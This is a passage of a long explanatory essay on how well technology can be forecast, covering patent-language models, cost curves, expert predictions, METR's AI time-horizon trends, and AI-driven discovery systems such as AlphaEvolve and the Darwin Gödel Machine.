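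In the main test, the researchers used patents from 2019 to 2023 to score pairs of codes that had never appeared together before 2024, then checked the scores against patents published in 2024. They counted as successes only the pairs that appeared together most often compared with what random assignment would produce, since two common codes can end up on the same patent by chance. In the broadest version of the test, these successes made up 0.005% of all the pairs.

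TechToken's scores had an AUC ("area under the curve") of about 0.94. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of technologies that did combine has a higher score than a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers also trained a version of Meta's Llama model on patents, and it scored at most 0.86 despite being about 25 times larger than TechToken. So the language of patents contains information about which technologies will combine next.

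The claim that the signal appears decades in advance is less secure. Fenoaltea and colleagues found that pairs of technology codes first combined in 2023 were already, on average, much more similar than random pairs in 2006, and that their similarity rose steadily afterwards. But two technologies in neighbouring fields may be described in similar language for decades without anyone being close to combining them. The researchers also give two different end dates for the patents they used to train TechToken, 2005 and 2023. If the later date is right, the training data already included some of these combinations when the model was used to measure how similar the codes had been in 2006. The test on 2024 patents avoids this problem because both possible end dates are before 2024.

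The scores are also little help in predicting when a combination will appear. When the researchers used patents from 2006 to 2010 to predict combinations in later five-year periods, TechToken did about as well for the more distant periods as for 2011 to 2015. A company could not tell from a high score whether to expect the combination in two years or in ten.

### Why most of the alarms would be false

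A model with an AUC of 0.94 can still be wrong about most of the combinations it predicts, because actual combinations are extremely rare. Suppose that 5 in every 100,000 pairs combine, the same rate as in the test (0.005%), and that a forecaster sets a threshold that catches 80% of them and raises a false alarm for 5% of the rest. Such a threshold is plausible for an AUC this high, although Fenoaltea and colleagues don't report one.

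Among 100,000 pairs, the forecaster would correctly flag 4 of the 5 that combine, along with about 5,000 of the 99,995 that don't. About one in every 1,250 flagged pairs would therefore combine, which is 16 times better than the one in 20,000 expected from picking pairs at random. This could help someone who can check thousands of candidates quickly, but a company that has to build a prototype for each one could not afford so many failures.

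The AUC doesn't show this because it compares one pair that combined with one that didn't, however rare the first kind is. Rarity alone does not change the AUC, although Fenoaltea and colleagues write that it is highly sensitive to the share of successes. The very top of the ranking could be much more accurate than my example's threshold suggests. A useful follow-up would report how many of the 100 highest-scoring pairs combined.

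Even a correct prediction that two technologies will be combined leaves most of the invention unspecified. Someone who forecast the first patent with codes for both chains and aircraft would still not have known to drive a propeller with a bicycle chain, as the Wright brothers did. The method also works only when both technologies already have codes and patents of their own.

The combinations that matter most may be the hardest to predict. Feng Shi and James Evans (*Nature Communications*, 2023) modeled which combinations to expect in tens of millions of papers and patents. Work that the model rated least likely was more likely to be among the most cited. It typically came from researchers in one field who solved a problem for readers in a distant one. TechToken did slightly better when Fenoaltea and colleagues counted only the pairs whose frequency most exceeded expectations, but a pair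 can become frequent without leading to anything important. A funder who backed only the most predictable combinations would probably miss many of the influential ones.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

Costs are easier to predict than combinations, because many technologies get cheaper at a fairly steady rate. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making a product falls by a fixed percentage every time total production doubles. Forecasters call this an experience curve, or Wright's law. Gordon Moore's prediction about computer chips suggests another rule, that cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. With $c$ for the cost of one unit, $x$ for the total number of units made so far and $t$ for time in years, the two laws are

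$$\text{Wright: } c = a\,x^{-w} \qquad\qquad \text{Moore: } c = b\,e^{-mt}$$

where $a$, $b$, $w$ and $m$ are constants that differ between technologies.

Whether Wright's law describes the cause of falling costs matters for policy. If it does, a government can make a technology cheaper sooner by subsidizing its production. If costs simply fall with time, the subsidy won't make them fall any faster.

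In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Wright's law, Moore's law and several others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, transistors, beer and solar panels. For each year in the record, they fitted each law only to earlier data and forecast later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind. A law that combined the two fitted past data well but made large forecasting errors, because its extra flexibility let it fit random variation. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so choosing a predictable technology improves a forecast more than choosing the best law.

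The two laws perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose a technology's cost falls by 10% a year while its total production grows by 30% a year. Production then doubles about every 2.6 years, and cost falls by 24% with each doubling. This history fits both Moore's law, with cost falling 10% a year, and Wright's law, with cost falling 24% per doubling. If cost falls as $e^{-mt}$ and total production grows as $e^{gt}$, the exponent in Wright's law is $w = m/g$. Nagy and colleagues found that the technologies in their data closely matched this formula.

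Forecasters can therefore use either law as long as production keeps growing as before. But for the same reason, the record can't easily show whether growing production lowered costs. Falling prices also attract more buyers, so lower costs could be part of the reason production grew. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik's study of solar modules is more informative on this point because they examined what had changed in the modules and the factories.

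### Solar panels twenty years ahead

A forecast of a future cost isn't very useful without some idea of how wrong it could be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked this out by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

- $y_t$ is the natural logarithm of the cost in year $t$.
- $\mu$ is the drift, or average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper.
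- $n_t$ is a random shock, such as a shortage of silicon. Its standard deviation is $K$.

In this model, costs don't return to an old trend line after a bad year. The next year's fall starts from the new, higher cost, so shocks accumulate. The forecast itself is simple: take the latest cost and continue the average trend. If shocks in different years are independent, the variance of the error after $\tau$ years, for a trend estimated from $m$ yearly changes, is about

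$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks. The second comes from a small error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead the forecaster extends it.

When Farmer and Lafond made thousands of such forecasts for 53 technologies, the squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. Shocks tend to persist, so a year of unusually slow progress often precedes another. They added a parameter, $\theta$, for the part of each shock that carries over into the next year, and found that 0.63 matched the errors well at horizons of up to 20 years. If $A$ stands for $\tau+\tau^2/m$, the variance is then

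$$K^2\left[A + \frac{2\theta}{1+\theta^2}\left(A - \frac{A}{m} - 1\right)\right]$$

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a $K$ of 0.15. The central estimate for 20 years ahead is $0.82 \times e^{-2} \approx 0.11$ dollars. With $A = 20 + 400/33 \approx 32.1$, the total variance is 1.33 and the standard deviation is 1.155. Two standard deviations on a logarithmic scale correspond to multiplying or dividing the central estimate by $e^{2.31} \approx 10$. The table gives the same calculation for shorter horizons, in 2013 dollars per watt.

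| Year | Central forecast | 95% range | Chance of costing more than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.74 | 0.55 to 1.01 | 26% |
| 2018 | 0.50 | 0.19 to 1.28 | 14% |
| 2023 | 0.30 | 0.07 to 1.29 | 8% |
| 2033 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 1.12 | 4% |

As the model forecasts further ahead, the range of likely prices for solar modules widens, but the probability that the price will have fallen rises. By 2033 the range covers a factor of 100, yet there is only a 4% chance that modules will cost more than they did in 2013. That forecast is too imprecise for deciding whether to build a solar factory, but it may be enough for judging whether solar power will be a serious competitor to coal.

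By 2024, Chinese manufacturers were selling solar modules in bulk for around 10 cents a watt, although import tariffs kept prices in the United States much higher. The model's central forecast for that year was 27 cents, so the bulk price was well below it but still within the forecast range.

The model can also use a technology's rate of cost decline to estimate the probability that it will be cheaper than a rival by a given date. Suppose a rival to solar cost a third as much in 2013 and its price never changes. In the central forecast, solar matches that price after 11 years. Allowing for forecast errors, the probability that solar is cheaper is 10% after 5 years, 50% after 11 and 78% after 20. Farmer and Lafond's version of this comparison also lets the rival's price fluctuate, which makes the date even less certain.

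### Technologies without a steady trend

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen. One was American nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by an average of about 13% a year in their data. They chose which technologies to drop using the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. In 1965 nuclear power looked likely to get cheaper, and for decades experts underestimated its cost in the United States by a factor of about three. The error ranges are therefore most reliable for technologies already known to be improving.

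Even among those, progress tended to be a little slower than forecasts made more than 11 years ahead, although few of the records were long enough to test this well. Technologies that improve faster are also less predictable. The price of milk fell by about 2% a year, and its yearly variation was about the same size. The cost of DNA sequencing typically more than halved each year (a drift of −0.84), but the standard deviation of the shocks was almost as large as the drift, at 0.83.

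Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, developed a similar way to put error ranges on forecasts from Wright's law. These forecasts require predicting future production, which adds another source of error.

Forecasters can't use any of these methods until a technology has a price, and preferably several years of prices. In 1950, solar modules had no cost curve that they could extend. Forecasters also can't tell from a cost curve what people will do with the technology once it is cheap.

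### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

People who forecast whole inventions usually rely on judgement instead. In 1967, Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had founded a research institute to study the future, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges score the list of predictions from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 wrong and 5 absurd. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, about 45% of the predictions had an average score of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate.

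This was a strict test. A prediction that got a 2 from seven judges and a 4 from the eighth failed, because its average was 2.25. The scale also counts predictions that were merely early as failures, which is right for judging timing but unfair to forecasters who were only trying to say what people would eventually invent.

Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's predictions into nine fields and found that about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in every other field. He suggests that forecasters should look for sustained trends in which falling costs let more people innovate, which in turn keeps the trend going. Forecasters of computing had such a trend in Moore's law, and Kahn and Wiener's results are what we would expect if rates of improvement are easier to predict than specific inventions.

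The computing predictions may also have been easier. Two of the four best-rated items on the whole list, "pervasive business use of computers" and multiple applications for lasers, predicted that existing inventions would spread. Many large companies already had computers in 1967, and people were already cutting materials with lasers. Two of the four worst-rated items predicted human hibernation, which would have required an invention that nobody knew how to make.

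Another of the worst-rated items was the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. The technical prerequisites were in place, since the United States had already blown a crater about 100 metres deep in the Nevada desert in 1962 to test the idea. The problem was that few people wanted harbours and canals contaminated with radiation, so a forecaster who knew the technology perfectly could still have got this wrong.

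Vague wording makes the overall score hard to interpret. The judges disagreed strongly about whether one forecast, "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", had come true. Almost any new exercise machine would satisfy it. We also have no record of what other experts in 1967 would have said about the same 100 items, so we can't tell whether Kahn and Wiener did better than their contemporaries.

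They were clearly overconfident, though, since fewer than half of the innovations on their main list arrived on time. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser considers the possibility that "very likely" meant something weaker, but they also gave odds of up to five to one in favour (a probability of 83%) to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, so those on the main list should have been even likelier.

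Kahn and Wiener's record is fairly typical. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that less than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise helped only slightly, and expertise in the particular subject didn't help at all. Predictions about a technology's effects were less accurate than those about the technology itself. Somebody in 1900 could more easily foresee that cars would become common than that they would create suburbs.

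### Breakthroughs that a magazine picked

In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) scored the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's *Technology Review* chose in 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005. The magazine's editors consulted experts and picked technologies they thought would soon have a profound effect on the economy. Funk looked up each one's sales, mostly for 2015.

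He left out seven picks, such as "enviromatics" and "untangling code", because their descriptions were too vague to match to any market. Of the other 33, only four had annual sales above $10 billion: data mining, smart power grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had sales below $100 million. The magazine also missed eight technologies with sales above $10 billion, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion.

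Funk blames too much emphasis on university science. The magazine described its picks mainly in terms of the underlying research and the professors leading it. But the iPhone combined a touchscreen, a small computer and a mobile phone, all of which already existed and were improving. Someone who tracked the cost and performance of those parts might have had a better chance of predicting it.

His list of misses favors his argument, however. He dates the smartphone from the iPhone in 2007, but phones that could send email and open web pages were on sale by 2003, so the editors may have thought it was too late to call them emerging. He also chose the missed technologies after they had succeeded, when they were easy to find.

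How accurate a forecast looks also depends on when it is scored. Natural language processing, one of the picks from 2001, had sales of only $1 billion to $5 billion in Funk's data. It has since become the basis of chatbots used by hundreds of millions of people. The magazine correctly predicted that it would have a profound effect, but this did not happen "soon". Funk also excluded "universal translation" as too vague, although phones can now translate conversations in dozens of languages.

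Funk concludes that the magazine's forecasts did worse than Kahn and Wiener's, but the two scores measure different things. Funk asked whether an innovation had become a large business within about 10 to 14 years, while Albright's judges asked only whether it had happened, so human hibernation would have counted if a single hospital had achieved it.

### Forecasts of AI progress

AI forecasters now mostly extend curves, as cost forecasters do. The best-known curve comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. Its researchers recorded how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's "time horizon" is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that the current set has 228 tasks and estimates GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes.

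METR estimates the horizon $h$ by fitting the probability $p$ that a model completes a task that takes people a time $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The constant $\beta$ measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes half of the one-hour tasks and 20% of the four-hour tasks.

In 2025 METR reported that the length of tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the same kind of data supported a plateau just as well. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that grows almost exponentially at first and then levels off. They placed its inflection point, where growth is fastest,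 on 6 June 2025.

A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, which Ge and colleagues' curve reaches in mid-2025. The best models then had time horizons of one and a half to two hours in the data the researchers used, so the curve implies a ceiling of three to four hours. In February 2026, the month they published it, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts at about 12 hours. METR had changed its set of tasks in the meantime. That change raised GPT-5's horizon by only about half, which is far too little to explain the gap.

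The sigmoid had fitted the earlier data very well, with an average squared error less than a tenth that of METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues had chosen the sigmoid's three constants to minimise that error on 15 models, while METR had fitted the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison wasn't like for like and said they weren't trying to make a rigorous forecast. As with Solé and colleagues' patent curves, a good fit to past data wasn't enough for an accurate forecast.

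METR's exponential forecast was also too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about one hour. Doubling every seven months would have brought the best models to a little over three hours a year later, about a quarter of what METR then measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, which would have implied about 15 hours. That is much closer to the measured horizon, but METR calculated the doubling time when most of the year was already over. The choice of which years to include in the trend affected the forecast more than anything else did.

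Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used hindcasting to test eight kinds of curve on METR's horizons and three other measures of AI capability. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Progress had not sped up on the fourth measure, in which a model gets only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools.

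Forecasters could draw the second line only after OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024. Before then, nothing in the curve showed that a new kind of model was coming or how much difference it would make. AI trends are therefore predictable in much the same way as cost trends, as long as people keep improving the same methods.

Ge and colleagues' second model helps explain this. They treat a system's overall ability as the product of several technologies, each of which follows its own S-shaped curve. As one levels off, the next takes over, so the total can look like a steady exponential for years. The total levels off when no new technology arrives. When they fitted this model with two technologies, the basic language model had its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning had its inflection point in June 2026. METR's measurements can't yet settle whether the June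 2026 date was right, because METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Epoch's broader index had not slowed by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. But a slowdown only begins at an inflection point, so three months may be too early to see one.

Experts have also been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Benchmarks may exaggerate the error, though. Epoch points out that the measures on which AI progress sped up are mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies can train models on them automatically.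 Forecasts about work that is harder to check could still be about right, or too optimistic.

### What each method predicts, and how far ahead

| Method | What it predicts best | Horizon | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of patents | Which existing technologies will combine | One year in the most reliable test | Very many false alarms, and little information about timing |
| Cost trends | Rate of improvement | Up to 20 years, with very wide error ranges | Needs several years of prices |
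| Expert lists | Spread of technologies that already exist | About 30 years, with fewer than half correct | Vague wording and overconfidence |
| Curves of AI capability | Rate, while methods stay the same | Months to about a year | New methods can change the trend |

None of these methods directly tests the order in which technologies appear, and a forecaster still has to know the prerequisites to predict that order. But cost trends can help with timing when an invention depends on one of its inputs becoming cheap, as the electrical production of aluminium depended on cheap electricity. The forecaster can then estimate the odds that the input will be cheap enough by a given year, although solar power suggests that the likely dates will often span decades.

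A technology's descendants are the hardest to predict because every method in the table needs some kind of record. Patent language can suggest what a technology will be combined with next, but only once there are enough patents about it. The CRISPR repeats that Ishino reported in 1987 had no patents, price or benchmark for these methods to use.

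## How AI systems explore and what they have discovered

AI systems have begun to make discoveries themselves. By 2026 they were finding flaws in widely used software and proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. The public learns of most of these discoveries from the companies that own the systems, and their announcements can't show whether discovery as a whole has sped up.

In an August 2026 METR note, *How much has discovery accelerated?*, Cunningham and Rush (2026) counted public discoveries regardless of who or what made them. They looked for a change in trend around January 2026 and found a sharp acceleration in reported software vulnerabilities, some in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in improvements to algorithmic efficiency.

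### Many more bugs, but no faster algorithms

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could exploit. The table gives four of the series, with the 2026 counts also given as a yearly rate.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | 2026 reports with some sign of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
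| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

The last column is a rough guide at best. For 14 of the 15 cURL reports, the only sign that AI was used is that the finder works for an AI security company. People who use AI to find a bug also don't have to say so, so the small numbers for Firefox and Microsoft could be far too low.

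Many of the new bugs are minor. Of the 15 cURL reports with a sign of AI, 12 had the lowest severity rating, compared with 10 of the other 21. But the number of reports with a higher rating also rose, from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. Attackers have not yet made much use of the extra bugs. The security company VulnCheck found that disclosed vulnerabilities rose by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while those known to have been exploited rose by only 10%. Exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so this gap may close.

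In algorithms, by contrast, little of the measured progress has been credited to AI. In the nanoGPT speedrun, competitors try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. By one estimate, training such a model became about 700 times more efficient between 2019 and 2026. Cunningham and Rush found five contributions credited to AI, which together account for a fairly small share of the gain. Records have come more regularly since September 2025, perhaps because some competitors used AI without saying so. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year since 2013 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. Only one change to Stockfish has been credited to a language model, and it made the program 0.6% faster.

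Cunningham and Rush offer several possible reasons for the difference. People may have spent more on looking for vulnerabilities. Anthropic, for example, pledged up to $100 million of free access to one of its models for finding and fixing them. Language models may be better at some kinds of discovery than at others. AI companies may be keeping improvements to their own algorithms secret, and some of the slow series may be poorly recorded.

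The amount of easy work that people had left undone is a more plausible reason for the difference than ease of checking alone, because a computer can time a training run as easily as it can test a bug. Old software contains huge numbers of flaws that nobody had looked for, whereas competitors in the speedrun had already found the easy gains. If this is right, the burst of vulnerability discoveries could slow down once AI has been through the old code.

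AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush expect that mistakes remain despite their own checks. All the series are public, so the data could miss faster progress inside AI companies.

In mathematics, counting papers is easy but not very informative. The preprint server arXiv received 377 combinatorics papers in January 2026 and 743 in July. Brand (2026) had a language model review 4,800 proofs from theoretical papers for *Where is the acceleration of science?* and found that the error rate had, if anything, risen in 2025. Many of the errors were simple ones that a language model could have caught before publication, so many researchers were apparently not using one to check their work.

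Lists of open problems are a better measure, because people wrote them before anyone knew which problems would be solved. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of 100. Between 2019 and 2025, mathematicians solved 13 of them, slightly less than two a year. In about the next eight months, three more were at least partly solved, two of them with AI. If solutions arrived at random at the old rate, there would still be a 13% chance of three or more in eight months, so Cunningham and Rush are right to call this kind of evidence weak.

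### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The next day it withdrew three because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

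Computers have checked about 42% of the main results step by step, using proofs written in the programming language Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* puts the number at 300, which is 42% of the 719 remaining manuscripts, and reports that people could need years to check everything. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

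Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an independent advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but that seems to be a mistake. The group advised OpenAI on how to publish them, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group has not endorsed them.

Lean guarantees that a proof's conclusion follows, but a person still has to check that the conclusion is the one in the paper, and that it is new and worth having. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with Lean code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks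 the code probably does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The release also includes only the successes. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, and published about one family of results for every 11 problems. An average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, each published family took about 32 hours in total, which is still very little computing for a research result. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Forecasters could then start to learn which kinds of problem the model solves.

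Even if only the machine-checked results hold up, the August verdict of "some" acceleration in mathematics was probably too cautious. But the release can't be used to calculate a new rate, because nobody outside OpenAI had the list of 4,000 problems beforehand or knows how quickly people were solving them. On 26 October OpenAI claimed three more major results, including a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, is mathematically sound. OpenAI has kept that 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decide what to do with it, so the proof shouldn't be counted yet.

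There is also a dispute over whether OpenAI's work was independent, much like the one over Bell's telephone. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on Navier–Stokes themselves, and they allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. If their allegations are true, the case is weaker evidence of what an AI system can find without help.

Some mathematicians can't follow the papers at all. One told a colleague that as a journal editor he would have put a paper on one of his favourite problems "straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). People can use a theorem without understanding its proof, but the methods in a proof are often more useful than the theorem. A correct proof that nobody can read may therefore lead to fewer new results than a clear one, unless later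 AI systems can learn its methods.

### AlphaEvolve

OpenAI has said little about how its model searches. Google DeepMind has explained its own system in more detail. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a program that improves other programs by trial and selection. It needs two things from the user, a working first program, which can be crude, and an evaluation function that scores any program automatically. It then repeats a cycle:

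1. It takes one program from a database as the parent, and several others as inspiration.
2. It puts these into a prompt, with their scores, and asks a language model for an improvement.
3. The language model proposes changes to particular lines of the parent, which produces a new program.
4. The evaluation function runs the new program and scores it, usually starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail early.
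5. Promising programs go into the database with their scores, and later cycles can build on them.

AlphaEvolve's database is its archive of stepping stones, and the design borrows from two older methods. MAP-Elites sorts solutions by their characteristics and keeps the best of each kind, so a mediocre program can survive if it is the best of an unusual kind. The other method keeps several separate populations that only occasionally exchange members, much like the pairs of students who found the best cures in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

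Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. For many of these problems, it evolved programs that search for an answer, rather than the answer itself. Each new program started from the best answer so far and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Programs that made large gains early gave way to others that made fine adjustments. The final answer often depended on several different programs run in sequence, and the last of them might have been useless if run first.

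The best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers, or matrices, with 48 multiplications. The previous record for a method that also extends to larger matrices was 49, and it had stood for 56 years. This result also shows why a famous discovery may not move an aggregate series. The work needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices grows roughly as $n^{\omega}$, and one of the series in the METR note tracks the lowest proven value of $\omega$. A method with 49 multiplications gives

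$$\omega = \log_4 49 \approx 2.807$$

while 48 gives about 2.792. By other methods, mathematicians had already reached 2.376 by 1990 and 2.3713 by 2024. Those methods save work only on matrices far too large for any computer, so AlphaEvolve's may well be more useful in practice, but it doesn't come near the theoretical record.

People set the objective throughout. A diagram in the paper labels the human's part "What?" and AlphaEvolve's part "How?". Google's commercial version also works towards metrics that the user specifies, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a later paper, says that AlphaEvolve can study many mathematical problems at once without much expert supervision for each. By contrast, the experts described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would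 guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both accounts could be true, since mathematical constructions often have a more obvious score than many scientific questions do.

AlphaEvolve offers some support for Stanley and Lehman's worry about single objectives, although it keeps its original target and adds others. Novikov and colleagues found that asking for good scores on several measures often improved the result on the one measure they cared about. They suspect that programs that do well on different measures have different structures, which gives the language model more varied material. Arthur and Polak's experiment with circuits also required a list of simpler needs to reach the adder.

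### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve improves programs that do a particular job. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system, described in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, that improves part of itself. It starts with a single coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. The agent rewrites its own code but leaves the language model unchanged. For example, it might give itself a better editing tool, or make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

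In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. It favours agents that score well and have few descendants, but any agent can be picked. The chosen agent studies the records of its failures, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the copy on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

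After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains also carried over to new tasks. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used during its evolution. When Zhang and colleagues gave that agent a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, while the first agent with the same model solved 19%.

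They also ran the system without the archive, so that each new agent had to build on the latest working version. The system did worse on both benchmarks, because one bad change made every later improvement harder. In the run with the archive, two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their parents.

This is some of the most direct evidence that an AI system benefits from keeping stepping stones, but it's weaker than it looks because the version without the archive couldn't go back even when its latest change was plainly a mistake. A better comparison would be a system that always returns to its best agent so far. That system would escape most bad changes without keeping any low-scoring agents, so if the full archive still beat it, we would know that the low-scoring agents themselves were useful. The two dips in the winning line suggest that they might be, but don't prove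 it, because the simpler system could have found another good route. One run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks and is expensive, so researchers can't rerun this history hundreds of times as Lehman and Stanley could with their mazes.

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewards high scores and neglected lines of descent, which makes it quite different from novelty search. Its rules don't measure how interesting or new an agent is, although Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the system, calls it an archive of "interesting agents" in *The Darwin Gödel Machine*.

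Its freedom is also narrower than the name suggests. An agent chooses which feature to work on next, but the researchers chose the benchmarks and wrote the rules for selecting parents, and the agents can't change either. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a later version could invent new tasks as it improves, so that it isn't limited to a single objective.

### Similar answers and narrower topics

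An archive can keep only the ideas that people or machines propose. If language models tend to propose the same ideas, a lot of AI research could end up on a few branches of the technology tree.

In 2025, Lan Pan, Hanbo Xie and Robert Wilson had several language models play Little Alchemy 2, a game where players combine items to make new ones. Most of the models discovered fewer items than people did. These models mainly tried the items they had used least, whereas people also favoured items that seemed likely to lead to many others. The exception was OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, which discovered far more items than the average person. This matters because most leading models now reason before they answer. However, lists of the game's combinations are easy to find online, so a model could do well partly from memory.

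*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, tested whether different models give different answers to questions with no single right answer. The researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers described time as a river or, less often, a weaver. Models from rival companies often gave very similar answers, perhaps because they learn from much the same text.

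For research, this could undo the advantage of having several teams. If the ten teams in the earlier example all asked a language model for an approach and got the same one, their combined chance of success could fall from 65% to close to a single team's 10%. The danger is smaller where a computer can easily check answers, since a team can then ask for hundreds of ideas and discard the bad ones. AlphaEvolve also gives its language model earlier programs and prompts it for something new, which should reduce repetition. Writing a metaphor about time is also very different from planning research, and Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether models repeat themselves as much when they plan experiments.

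In a 2026 *Nature* article, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and colleagues examined the use of AI across about 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a range of topics about 5% narrower, and later papers that cited the same AI paper engaged less with one another. Hao and colleagues think AI draws scientists towards subjects with plenty of data. Productive scientists may be quicker to take up AI, so the tools probably don't account for all of the threefold difference in output. Much of the record predates modern language models, so the findings apply more to machine learning as an instrument than to AI as an author.

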